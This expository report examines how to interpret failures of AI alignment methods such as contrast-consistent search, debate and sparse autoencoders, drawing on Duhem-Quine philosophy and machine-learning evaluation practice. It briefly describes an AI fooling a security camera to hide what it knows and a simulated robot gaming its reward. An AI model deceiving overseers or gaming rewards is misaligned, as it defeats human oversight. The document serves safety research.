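# What the failure of one alignment method shows about the approach behind it

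## Methods, approaches and what it means for one to fail

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend, including when those people can no longer check the work themselves. Researchers propose techniques, test them on existing systems and publish the results. The techniques often fail, and the reason is rarely obvious. The programmers may have made a mistake, the test may have been too weak to show anything, or the idea behind the technique may be wrong. In this report, a method is a specific procedure that someone can run, with a fixed algorithm or protocol, and an approach is the broader idea that the method is one attempt to put into practice.

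*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) criticised contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding out what a language model knows without relying on what it writes. Five of the six researchers were more than 95% confident that CCS would not be directly helpful for carrying out an alignment strategy. They were 70% confident of the same about the approach CCS belongs to, the wider class of unsupervised methods that look for consistency. On the same evidence, they therefore gave the approach at least six times as high a chance of being directly helpful as the method (30% against less than 5%). The hard part of judging any failed method is deciding how big that gap should be.

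### What the techniques are for

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. As it processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to compute the output. A probe is a small classifier trained on those activations to predict something about the text, such as whether a statement is true. Researchers use probes because a model's output can differ from the information it holds. A model that has learned to imitate people will repeat their misconceptions, and one that has learned to get high ratings from people may write falsehoods that the raters cannot catch.

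Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the general problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and picks its actions by predicting what the security camera will show. Some actions would fool the camera. To predict the picture correctly after such an action, the model must somewhere represent that the camera no longer shows the room, and the problem is to make it report this. Training it on human answers to easy cases may not be enough, because a model that reports the truth and one that reports what a human would believe give the same answers wherever the humans are right.

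*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which was meant to work without human answers. CCS writes out a yes-no question twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No" as the answer, and trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities of being true that add up to one and are not both near a half. The method assumes that truth has this consistency and that few other features inside a model do. The paper reported CCS as a success, with probes averaging 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers.

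Debate addresses a neighbouring problem, scalable oversight, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues define in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) as the ability to supervise models reliably in a way that keeps working after the models reach broadly human-level performance. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had proposed a game for this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge who knows less than they do decides who won. The method depends on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues said that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate, who may be arguing for the wrong answer, tries to convince the judge.

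A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network used to read a model's activations. It rewrites them as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then reconstructs the original activations from that list (*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, 2026). Researchers hope that each feature will match a single concept that a person can name. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) also describes a larger "dream" of listing all of a model's features and thereby guaranteeing that the model will not deceive anyone.

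### Five levels at which a verdict can fall

"It failed" can refer to one run of a program, an implementation (the code, settings, data and model used on one occasion), the method, the approach, or the research goal that the approach serves. The table shows these five levels for CCS, using one of Farquhar and colleagues' set-ups, and for debate, using the experiment in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022).

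| Level | CCS | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Run | One probe, trained from one random starting point | One judge's answer to one question |
| Implementation | Film reviews in one prompt template; activations from layer 30 of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters | Human-written arguments about long stories; 194 online workers as judges; 90 seconds per question |
| Method | Training a probe to minimise the CCS loss | Single-turn debate: one argument for each of two answers, no replies |
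| Approach | Finding a model's knowledge, without labels, through its consistency | Letting opposed advocates argue before a judge who knows less |
| Research goal | Eliciting latent knowledge | Scalable oversight |

A single training run can be very misleading. Farquhar and colleagues trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points. In one experiment, the text described a character, Alice, who always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. On those texts, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's answer, and most of the others predicted the correct topic. The probes differed only in their starting values, so a researcher who had trained just one could have concluded either that CCS finds Alice's answer or that it finds the correct topic.

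What makes CCS one method is its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For each question the loss is

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two versions of the question. The first term grows when the probabilities fail to add up to one, and the second grows when the probe refuses to commit itself. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 cost 0.01. A shrug of 0.5 and 0.5 costs 0.25, and calling both versions likely, at 0.9 and 0.8, costs 1.13. Somebody could write a different formula for the same property, look for a different property that knowledge ought to have, or search in some other way. Each change would produce a new method inside the old approach.

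The approach behind debate has already produced several methods, and a bad result for one is little evidence by itself about the others. Irving and colleagues wanted to train AI agents against each other over many games. Parrish and colleagues trained no agents and paid freelance writers to argue for the answers they were assigned. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) redesigned the protocol because the original assumed an honest debater with unrealistic amounts of computation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a version in which one model proposes an answer and a critic is free to agree with it.

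A claim that an approach has failed also covers methods nobody has developed yet, so it is less certain than a claim that one method has failed. Supporting it takes either a long run of failed attempts or an argument that applies to the untried methods too. Bowman and colleagues account for this in their experimental plan. In an inner loop, people without expert knowledge try to get reliable work out of a model using one version of an oversight technique. An outer loop repeats this with revised versions, and the researchers judge the type of strategy only when the outer loop ends.

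### Kinds of failure

Results that people call failures also differ in what they establish. A null result, which finds no detectable difference between a method and its comparison, is often the least informative. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments to their earlier design. With only a mild incentive to abstain when unsure, judges who had up to five minutes with the story and some extracts from it chose the right answer 74.8% of the time. When they could also read the opening arguments, the figure was 72.8%. This gap is too small to distinguish from chance, so the study detected no effect of the arguments with these 16 judges and questions, but it does not rule one out.

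A method can also work but still lose to a baseline, a simpler procedure it must beat to show that it adds something. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised in ways that did not appear in the training data. An ordinary linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations, was nearly perfect. Probes that used a handful of SAE features learned the training cases but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

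People can disagree about whether such a loss counts against the method or the broader approach. The researcher Sam Marks replied that the result exposed limits of interpretability in general, the effort to understand models from the inside, more than limits of SAEs, since even a perfect SAE might not have won at that task. CCS has also been compared with simpler methods. Farquhar and colleagues got similar performance from principal component analysis and k-means clustering, two standard techniques for finding structure in data that don't use the consistency requirement. If those do as well, the accuracy of CCS is not evidence for the idea that was supposed to explain it.

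A counterexample can also show that a method fails. Christiano and colleagues describe their research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would go wrong. The situation only has to be possible, not likely, and one is enough to reject the strategy. That standard is right for somebody who wants a worst-case guarantee, but an engineer who wants a tool that usually works may not be troubled by the same counterexample. Farquhar and colleagues produced an experimental counterexample for CCS by adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film review prompt. Many of the resulting probes distinguished prompts by the added word instead of by the review.

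A proof of a limitation covers cases that nobody has tested. Farquhar and colleagues proved that for any yes-no property of the questions, such as whether a question contains an even number of letters, there is a possible probe that classifies questions by that property and has a perfect CCS loss. Better code or a larger model cannot change that. But the proof applies only to this loss, and it leaves open whether training would ever find such a probe, or whether probes as simple as the ones in use could do this.

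A method's failure is easiest to miss when the method scores well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built SAEs with part of the network held at random values, so that it could not learn what an SAE is supposed to learn. These versions scored 0.87 on a standard measure of interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing a model's behaviour. Good scores on these measures are therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found real features. Debate has a milder version of the problem. Elasky and colleagues point out that when the judge cannot see the source text, debaters may help simply by quoting it, which is useful but different from helping the judge see through a bad argument.

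### Three diagnoses and two ways to overreach

People usually blame a failure on a bad implementation, a model or test that was too weak, or a flaw in the idea. The critics of CCS considered all of these when one of their own experiments failed. They suspected that CCS could pick up the beliefs of somebody a model was imitating, so they assembled statements that implied a political stance and the mistaken beliefs that go with it. The resulting probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy. Afterwards, the critics thought it moderately likely that their code had a bug, and also moderately likely that Chinchilla, a model from 2022, was not powerful enough to detect the pattern. They also listed the possibility that their hypothesis was wrong, but most of them still put the hypothesis at 90 to 95% likely, a little lower than before, and one put it at 75%.

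The experiment could not show whether the method failed because of a bug, a weak model or a flaw in the idea, and each requires a different response. Researchers can fix a bug and rerun the experiment. If the model is too weak, they need a stronger one, which can mean waiting years. A flaw in the idea is a reason to stop, but they still have to work out which idea is flawed. The formula may fail to capture the intended property, in which case the method is flawed. Or too many things besides knowledge may share that property, which would cast doubt on the approach. Smith and colleagues still found it "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues" after all their work on SAEs.

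One mistake is to condemn an approach on thin evidence. Parrish and colleagues warned that their single-turn result was not a strong reason to doubt debate in general. Two later studies would have contradicted a reader who ignored that warning and dismissed debate in 2022. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges of debates were more accurate than judges who heard a lone consultant, and in 2026 Elasky and colleagues found gains over consultancy in three of five pairings of models. Between these studies, researchers continued to work on the approach. Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what a safety argument based on debate would have to establish.

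The opposite mistake is to excuse every failure of an approach. After the single-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need counter-arguments. They rightly tested this, and the counter-arguments did not help. They then suggested that debate might still be useful elsewhere, such as on highly technical tasks. Each step is reasonable on its own, but a determined supporter can respond to every failure this way, because an approach as broad as debate will always have untested settings.

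## Why a failure does not say which assumption was wrong

Some critics of CCS could not tell whether it failed because of a bug, a weak model or a wrong hypothesis. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem at the start of the twentieth century in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. A physicist rarely derives a prediction from one hypothesis alone, but also relies on assumptions about the instruments and a good deal of accepted theory. When the prediction fails, the mistake could be in the hypothesis, the assumptions or the theory.

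### Duhem's argument

One of Duhem's examples is an experiment by Otto Wiener on polarised light. F. E. Neumann had assumed that such light vibrates parallel to the plane of polarisation, and Wiener wanted to refute him. Wiener reasoned that if Neumann was right, a beam reflected from glass at 45 degrees should interfere with the incoming beam and produce alternating light and dark bands. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong.

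Duhem then pointed out that Wiener had also assumed that light consists of vibrations at right angles to the ray, that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the light's intensity, and that a photographic plate reacts more strongly where the light is more intense. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's hypothesis by giving up the assumption about kinetic energy and measuring intensity by potential energy instead. Wiener could strictly conclude only that at least one of his assumptions was false.

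Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, writes the argument out in symbols. If a hypothesis H implied an observation O by itself, a failure to observe O would refute H. With a set of auxiliary assumptions A, the reasoning becomes:

- If H and A are both true, then O.
- Not O.
- Therefore H and A are not both true.

The conclusion is that H is false, A is false, or both are. Wiener could still blame Neumann's hypothesis, but only by assuming that everything else was correct. Duhem commented that such a conclusion is only as good as the confidence in those other assumptions. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who cannot dissect a patient and has to locate an illness from symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and inspect each wheel.

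Similar failures can have different causes. In the 1840s, Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier kept the theory, dropped the assumption that there were no further planets, and calculated where another one would have to be. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846, less than a degree from the predicted position. Leverrier tried the same thing with Mercury, whose orbit was shifting slightly faster than the theory predicted. He proposed a planet called Vulcan, but nobody could find it. This time Newton's theory was at fault, even though the discrepancy was less than an eightieth of a degree per century. Einstein's general relativity explained the shift in 1915.

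Physicists do eventually settle such questions. Duhem thought they did it by "good sense", a feeling for what is reasonable that goes beyond logic. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Jean-Baptiste Biot had defended the particle theory for years by adding corrections to it, and he could have added another without contradicting himself. Duhem approved of his decision to give up the theory instead.

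In *Duhem's problem revisited*, Dietrich and Honenberger (2018) object that good sense gives scientists no concrete guidance, because it is unclear how anyone could tell who has it. Duhem's own career tends to support their objection. According to Gillies, he chose the wrong side in almost every scientific controversy he joined, rejecting atoms, Maxwell's electrodynamics and relativity.

### Quine's stronger claim

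Duhem meant his argument for physics. He thought a physiologist could test an idea about the spinal nerves fairly directly, by cutting one and seeing whether the body part loses movement but keeps sensation. Gillies agrees that the argument has limits but doubts that they match the borders between sciences. Observation can directly refute some hypotheses in physics, such as Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses, and some hypotheses in other sciences depend on auxiliary assumptions as much as Wiener's did.

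The same is true within alignment research. Running a probe can refute the claim that it scores above 80% on a particular set of questions, but the broader claim that consistency is a way to find what a model knows predicts no score without many further assumptions.

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine went much further in his 1951 article *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*. He argued that experience tests the whole of science at once, including mathematics and logic. "Any statement can be held true come what may", he wrote, if we are willing to make drastic enough changes elsewhere. Quine's version would give far more support than Duhem's to someone who never wanted to give up an approach, although people often treat the two as a single "Duhem-Quine thesis".

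It is also much less plausible that a failure casts doubt on everything anyone believes, even though it can cast doubt on many assumptions. Gillies points out that Adams and Leverrier used a fairly large group of assumptions to predict the orbit of Uranus, but these did not include the assumption that bees collect nectar to make honey.

Adolf Grünbaum objected in 1960 that rejecting an auxiliary assumption is not enough to save a hypothesis after a failed prediction. The assumption needs a replacement that, together with the hypothesis, implies what people observed, and logic does not guarantee that a non-trivial one exists. Grünbaum thought this refuted Duhem. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, replies that Duhem claimed only that no experiment conclusively refutes a hypothesis in isolation, not that every hypothesis can be saved.

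Grünbaum's point still applies to a supporter of a failed method who says that something else must have gone wrong. The supporter needs to name something that would have produced this particular result. For example, CCS probes sorted film reviews by whether the researchers had added "Banana" or "Shed". A bug was not a very good explanation, because it is hard to think of one that would make the probes pick out exactly the word the researchers had inserted.

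Larry Laudan criticised Quine and his followers more broadly. According to the editors who reprinted Duhem's chapter, he judged such claims to be either "true but innocuous or dramatic and false". Logic alone never forces anybody to abandon an idea, which is the true but innocuous claim. The dramatic claim, that keeping the idea is always as reasonable as dropping it, does not follow from this, and Biot evidently did not believe it.

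### The argument applied to a machine-learning test

Suppose a researcher trains a CCS probe and predicts that it will answer more questions correctly than the model does when asked directly. The prediction has this form:

- If the idea is sound, and the code, tuning, data, model size, metric and task are all in order, then the probe will probably win.
- The probe does not win.
- Therefore, probably, the idea is unsound or at least one of the other six is out of order.

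The word "probably" is there because even a sound method can have an unlucky run. The table gives an invented example of how each of the six auxiliaries could fail.

| Auxiliary | What has to be true | How it could be false here |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The program does what the method's designers specified | It pairs a statement with the negation of a different statement |
| Tuning | The training settings allow the method to reach a good solution | The researcher stops training too early |
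| Data | The examples pose the problem that the method is meant to solve | Many questions are ambiguous, so both "Yes" and "No" are defensible |
| Model size | The model is capable enough to contain what the method looks for | The model does not know the answers, so no probe could find them |
| Metric | The score rises when the method does its job | The answer key has errors, and the probe loses points for being right |
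| Task | A sound approach would make a difference on this task | The model already says everything it knows, so asking it directly works just as well |

Which assumptions count as auxiliaries depends on what is being tested. The CCS loss is part of the idea when a researcher tests CCS itself, but it becomes a seventh auxiliary when she tests the broader approach of finding knowledge through consistency, because a poor formula could fail even if the approach is sound. Someone defending the approach can therefore always blame at least one more assumption than someone defending the method, which is a legitimate reason for Farquhar and colleagues to have judged the two differently.

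Each of the six labels also covers more than one assumption. Reynolds (2015), in *The Duhem-Quine thesis and the dark matter problem*, discusses the failed prediction that the orbital speeds of stars and gas would drop far from the centre of a galaxy. The speeds actually stay roughly level. Reynolds names three explicit assumptions behind the prediction: Newton's second law, his law of gravitation and the formula for acceleration in circular motion. The implicit ones are "probably too numerous to list" and include everything physicists believe about how stars produce light.

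Sometimes a prediction fails because of an assumption that nobody has written down. Dietrich and Honenberger describe how Lucien Cuénot bred yellow mice in 1905 and expected three yellow offspring for every one of another colour. He got about 2.55, and never found a yellow mouse that produced only yellow offspring. Cuénot proposed that egg and sperm did not combine at random, and Thomas Hunt Morgan proposed a change to the theory of what each of them carries. W. E. Castle and C. C. Little noticed that everyone had assumed all embryos were equally likely to survive. The results could be explained if embryos with two copies of the yellow factor died, and Cuénot's crosses had produced fewer young than usual. Only the unstated assumption about survival had to change, not the explicit parts of Mendel's theory. An equivalent in machine learning might be the assumption that a software library processes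 inputs in full, when it silently cuts off long ones. A researcher would never think to list that assumption.

Small doubts about each auxiliary assumption add up quickly. If a researcher is 92% sure of each of the six, and they are independent, she should be only about 61% sure that all of them hold (0.92⁶ ≈ 0.61). To be 95% sure of the whole set, she needs to be more than 99% sure of each one.

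### Sharing out the blame by probability

Logically, any assumption in the list could be the false one, but researchers trust some of them much more than others. Bayesian philosophers think these differences in trust are the way to solve Duhem's problem. They give each assumption a probability before the experiment, then use Bayes' theorem to raise the probability of assumptions that made the result likely and lower the probability of those that made it unlikely.

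Jon Dorling worked out the best-known example in 1979, and *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (Mayo, 1997) gives his numbers. Astronomers had used Newton's theory to calculate a gradual acceleration of the moon, assuming that friction from the tides was too weak to matter, and had got the wrong value. Dorling gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption about tides 0.6, and treated the two as independent. If both were true, the observed value was impossible. If only the assumption about tides was true, the observed value had a very small probability, ε. If that assumption was false, the probability was 50ε, whether or not Newton's theory was true.

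| Newton's theory | Tides negligible | Probability before | × probability of the observed value | = weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 50ε | 18ε |
| False | True | 0.06 | ε | 0.06ε |
| False | False | 0.04 | 50ε | 2ε |

The weights add up to 20.06ε. Newton's theory is true in rows whose weights total 18ε, so its new probability is 18 / 20.06, or 0.897, which is almost unchanged. The same failed prediction lowers the probability of the auxiliary assumption about tides from 0.6 to 0.06 / 20.06, or 0.003.

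When their own experiment on political stances failed, most of the critics of CCS likewise doubted the code and the model more than their hypothesis. But a failure should normally count more against an alignment approach than the moon's motion counted against Newton's theory. In Dorling's example, no rival theory made the moon's observed motion at all likely, so the observation gave little reason to doubt Newton's. By contrast, a method's failure to beat a baseline is very likely if the idea behind it doesn't work.

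In *The Bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001), Michael Strevens objected that this standard solution begs the question against people who think the problem cannot be solved. As Dietrich and Honenberger explain, Dorling uses more information than the fact that the theory and the auxiliary are not both true. Strevens calculated the effect of that fact alone and found that the division of blame then depends almost entirely on how probable each was beforehand. He concluded that experimenters should test a hypothesis with the most probable auxiliaries they can get, because doubtful ones take the blame when a test fails.

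Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman answered Strevens in 2005 with a lottery example. Let H be the claim that the winning ticket is one of numbers 1 to 5 or number 11, and let A be the claim that it is one of numbers 4 to 9. Each covers six tickets, so they start out equally probable. Then we learn that the winner is among 1 to 3 or 6 to 9. This rules out tickets 4 and 5, the only ones that would make both H and A true. Of the tickets left, three would make H true and four would make A true, so A is now more probable than H. Evidence that refutes a combination usually contains other information, which Strevens's calculation leaves out. Fitelson and Waterman preferred Dorling's looser version for this reason. They seem right about machine learning, where a failed run also leaves behind training curves, individual wrong answers and much other evidence about what went wrong.

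Mayo rejects the Bayesian approach to the problem. Her simplest objection is that Dorling's calculation also works in reverse. If someone gives the auxiliary a prior probability of 0.9 and the theory 0.6, and swaps the other numbers to match, the failure counts mainly against the theory. The calculation shows what a person with particular beliefs would conclude, but not whether those beliefs are justified. She also doubts that anyone can say how probable the moon's motion would have been if Newton's theory were false, because the alternatives include theories nobody has thought of.

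Her alternative is to test the auxiliaries separately. Anyone who blames one of them should have evidence from what she calls a severe test, meaning one that would very probably have given a different result if that auxiliary were not at fault. Duhem compared the scientist to a doctor, who cannot dissect the patient. She replies that a doctor can still order a strep test, which detects one condition without anybody having to list all the others. In the same way, a researcher can deliberately recreate the suspected fault and see whether it produces the failure. If it doesn't, the researcher has to look for another explanation, however appealing the first one was. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) likewise proposes grading auxiliaries by how well they have stood up to testing, and argues that this works as well as the Bayesian method.

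Dietrich and Honenberger think Duhem was right that the logic of a failed test cannot show which assumption was wrong. In their view, every proposed solution adds information to that logic, and they judge the proposals by how much relevant information each can use. They agree with Mayo that separate tools are needed to check particular auxiliary assumptions, but they also count the Bayesian calculations as solutions when the extra information is available.

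The two sides are closer in practice than they seem, because separate tests can supply the probabilities that Mayo finds arbitrary. Dietrich and Honenberger illustrate this with an example from Elliott Sober. A researcher believes that a cell is stained, but it looks unstained, and she doesn't know which of two microscopes she is using. She can test both on cells she already knows to be stained or unstained. Suppose that stained cells look unstained 6 times in 100 under one microscope and 14 times in 100 under the other, while unstained cells look unstained 98 and 99 times in 100, respectively. Her observation is at least seven times as likely if the cell is unstained, whichever microscope she is using. She can therefore give up her belief about the cell without finding out which microscope it was.

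### An illustrative calculation for a failed method

Suppose a research team thinks there is a 50% chance that an approach is sound. If it is sound and the auxiliary assumptions all hold, the team's experiment has a 90% chance of success. Otherwise it has a 10% chance, to allow for flukes. The team also treats whether the approach is sound and whether the auxiliary assumptions hold as independent. If the experiment fails, the team should lower its confidence in the approach, and by more if it was more confident in the auxiliary assumptions.

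If the approach is unsound, the chance of failure is 0.9. If it is sound, the chance is 0.1 when the auxiliary assumptions hold and 0.9 when they don't, so the overall chance is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is. Because the approach started with a 50% probability of being sound, its probability after a failure is that average divided by the sum of the average and 0.9.

| Confidence in the auxiliaries | Chance of failure if the approach is sound | Approach after the failure |
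|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74 | 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.9) = 45% |
| 60% | 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42 | 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.9) = 32% |
| 95% | 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14 | 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.9) = 13% |

A failure counts against an approach only to the extent that we were confident in the auxiliary assumptions. The same failure lowers confidence in the approach from 50% to 45% if the experiment was careless, and to 13% if it was careful. With no confidence in the auxiliary assumptions, confidence in the approach would stay at 50%.

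The failure also makes the auxiliary assumptions less likely to hold. In the middle case, their probability started at 60%. If they hold, the probability of failure is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, and if they don't, it is 0.9. Their new probability is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.66, or about 45%. This means a supporter can correctly say that something was probably wrong with the set-up, with a probability of about 55%, while a critic can correctly say that the approach is now less likely to be sound, since its probability has fallen from 50% to 32%.

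The team would do better to check the set-up. If the auxiliary assumptions held, the probability that the approach is sound drops to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 10%. If one of them was broken, the probability returns to 50%, because on these numbers a broken experiment fails just as often with a sound idea as with an unsound one. The 32% is a weighted average of these two outcomes, and until someone checks, it mostly reflects ignorance about the experiment.

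Particle physics has a real case of a failure in which the auxiliary assumptions were well understood. Mättig and Stöltzner (2018), in *Model Choice and Crucial Tests*, recount the search for the Higgs boson, a particle without which the standard theory could not explain why other particles have mass. Essentially no experiment before 1989 could have detected the Higgs, so its absence from the data from those experiments was very little evidence against it. The LEP collider at CERN did not find it, but physicists knew LEP's sensitivity well enough to say that a Higgs with a mass of 114.4 GeV or less should have shown up, so they ruled out only that range. LEP's successor, the Large Hadron Collider, found the particle in 2012 at about 125 GeV.

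## Checking whether the implementation was at fault

The physicists at LEP could rule out a range of Higgs masses because they knew what their detector would have recorded if the Higgs had a mass in that range. Machine-learning researchers rarely know their own code that well. A program with a serious mistake will often finish running and produce a model that gives sensible-looking answers, so it is worth checking whether the code implemented the idea correctly before blaming the idea for a failure.

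### Why the mistakes are hard to see

A mistake in ordinary software often causes a crash or an obviously wrong result. A learning program adjusts its model to reduce the loss, and it can do this despite many mistakes. If a tenth of the training labels are wrong, the model usually ends up somewhat worse, and nobody can tell from the score alone how good it should have been.

A rising score can also mislead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) studied simulated robots trained with rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. In a swimming task, a robot could earn about 130 points by curling up and flailing. Its learning curve looked like progress, and only the video showed that it had not learned to swim. The code was not at fault here, but a rising curve can conceal a bug in the same way.

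Faults also combine. Enam points out in *Why is machine learning 'hard'?* that an ordinary program can go wrong in its algorithm or its code, while a learning system can also go wrong in its data or its model. With ten possible mistakes in each, that makes 10,000 combinations instead of 100. One kind of fault can also look like another. Enam once saw a training loss that jumped at regular intervals, which looked like a problem with the data but happened because the program failed to shuffle the examples. Since a fix can take hours or days to test, people run several experiments at once, so they cannot use the results of one to design the next.

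### Reproducing a known result and fitting a few examples

The natural first check is to run the implementation on a case with a published result. Henderson and colleagues advise researchers to match the original results of a baseline before comparing anything with it. Their own experiment supports this advice. They ran two algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, from several public codebases on a task in which a simulated cheetah learns to run. The table gives the average score and its standard error over five runs, with the same small network and settings.

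| Codebase | TRPO | DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Code by TRPO's inventors | 1,939 ± 140 | – |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 4,198 ± 606 |
| rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1,573 ± 385 |
| rllabplusplus | – | 2,771 ± 535 |

Whether TRPO or DDPG does better depends on which implementations are compared, even though all of them run and carry the algorithm's name. DDPG did about twenty times better than TRPO when both came from OpenAI Baselines, but the TRPO code written by its inventors did slightly better than rllab's DDPG.

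For CCS, this check would mean repeating the original experiment and getting roughly the published 71.2% before trying the method on anything new. A known case run alongside the real test is called a positive control. Matching that figure is only a minimum, because the original researchers may not have got the best results possible with the method.

A quicker check is to train on about ten examples. A model with thousands of adjustable weights can memorise ten examples, so if its loss stays well above zero, something is wrong with the code or the training settings. This check takes minutes, but it misses some mistakes. Suppose a CCS program pairs each statement with the negation of a different statement. The probe can memorise the wrong pairs as easily as the right ones, so the program passes. To find that mistake, somebody has to print a few of the pairs and read them.

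### Varying the seed

A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as a network's starting values. Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on the cheetah task ten times, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. A standard test comparing the two averages gave p = 0.0016, which would normally convince a reader that the groups came from different algorithms. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this result shows that such a difference can arise by chance, but not how often. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

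Testing with too few seeds can hide a real advantage or create a false one. On a walking task, the algorithm ACKTR scored about 44% higher than DDPG, but the 95% interval ran from 81% lower to 112% higher. A null result with an interval that wide is not a reason to give up on either algorithm.

Newer work has the same problem in its testing. *LongR* (2026), a paper on a method for training language models to reason over long texts, tested one finished model three times, changing only the seed used to generate its answers. The model's score ranged from 35.8% to 37.8%, so a method that adds one percentage point could easily look useless in a single comparison. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that researchers were testing reasoning models with different sampling settings, software, hardware and numbers of seeds, so some of the published differences between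 models may come from the testing.

### Tuning the method and the baseline equally

Researchers choose some settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts, such as how large each adjustment to the network should be. Searching for good values is called tuning. Tuning one method more thoroughly than another can change which one performs better, even when the code has no bugs.

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, showed this with the LSTM, a 1997 network design that newer ones had apparently overtaken. They compared models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On a standard collection of news text, earlier papers had reported 69.0 for an LSTM, 65.4 for the newer recurrent highway network and 64.0 for NAS, a design found by automated search. Melis and colleagues gave all three the same number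 of parameters and the same automatic tuner, which needed about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. The LSTM then scored 58.3, NAS 59.7 and the highway network 62.2. Retraining with new random seeds suggested that a gap of 1.0 was more than noise.

The highway network improved by about 3 points and the LSTM by more than 10. Melis and colleagues thought this was most likely because the highway network's inventors had already tuned it during development, though they could not rule out that their own set-up favoured LSTMs. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe this as a general bias: people who introduce a method usually know it much better than its competitors. Poor tuning is therefore a weak explanation when a method's inventors report that it lost to a baseline, because they probably tuned their own method harder. If somebody else reports the loss, it is fair to ask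 how many settings they tried.

The number of settings a team tries also matters. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven versions of the generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to make realistic images by training one network to produce them and another to spot the fakes. They tried 100 random settings for each version on each of four sets of images, then retrained with the best settings 50 times. No version won on all four sets, and one came first on celebrity faces but last on handwritten digits. A "bad" version could beat a "good" one if the researchers tried many settings for the first and few for the second. When they tried only a few settings for every version, they could not establish any ranking. Repeating their study would take nearly seven years on a single graphics processor, so most teams have to settle for less certainty.

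Even a careful search can mislead if it covers the wrong settings. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, repeated a well-known comparison of two training algorithms, SGD and Adam, on an image task. When they tuned only the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, SGD performed better. When they also tuned a small constant in Adam called ε, the two performed about equally well. The first result was statistically significant, but a significance test accounts only for chance variation within the chosen search, not for the choice of which settings to search. Cooper and colleagues call a procedure deceptive if it could support opposite conclusions depending on the search or on luck.

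Unequal tuning can still make a new method look better than it is. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 training algorithms for language models, many of which had a reputation for being much faster than AdamW, the usual choice. Equal tuning removed most of that advantage, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best alternatives were only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. The rankings also changed during training, so an experimenter who stopped early could have misjudged which algorithm was best.

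### Asking a second team to build it again

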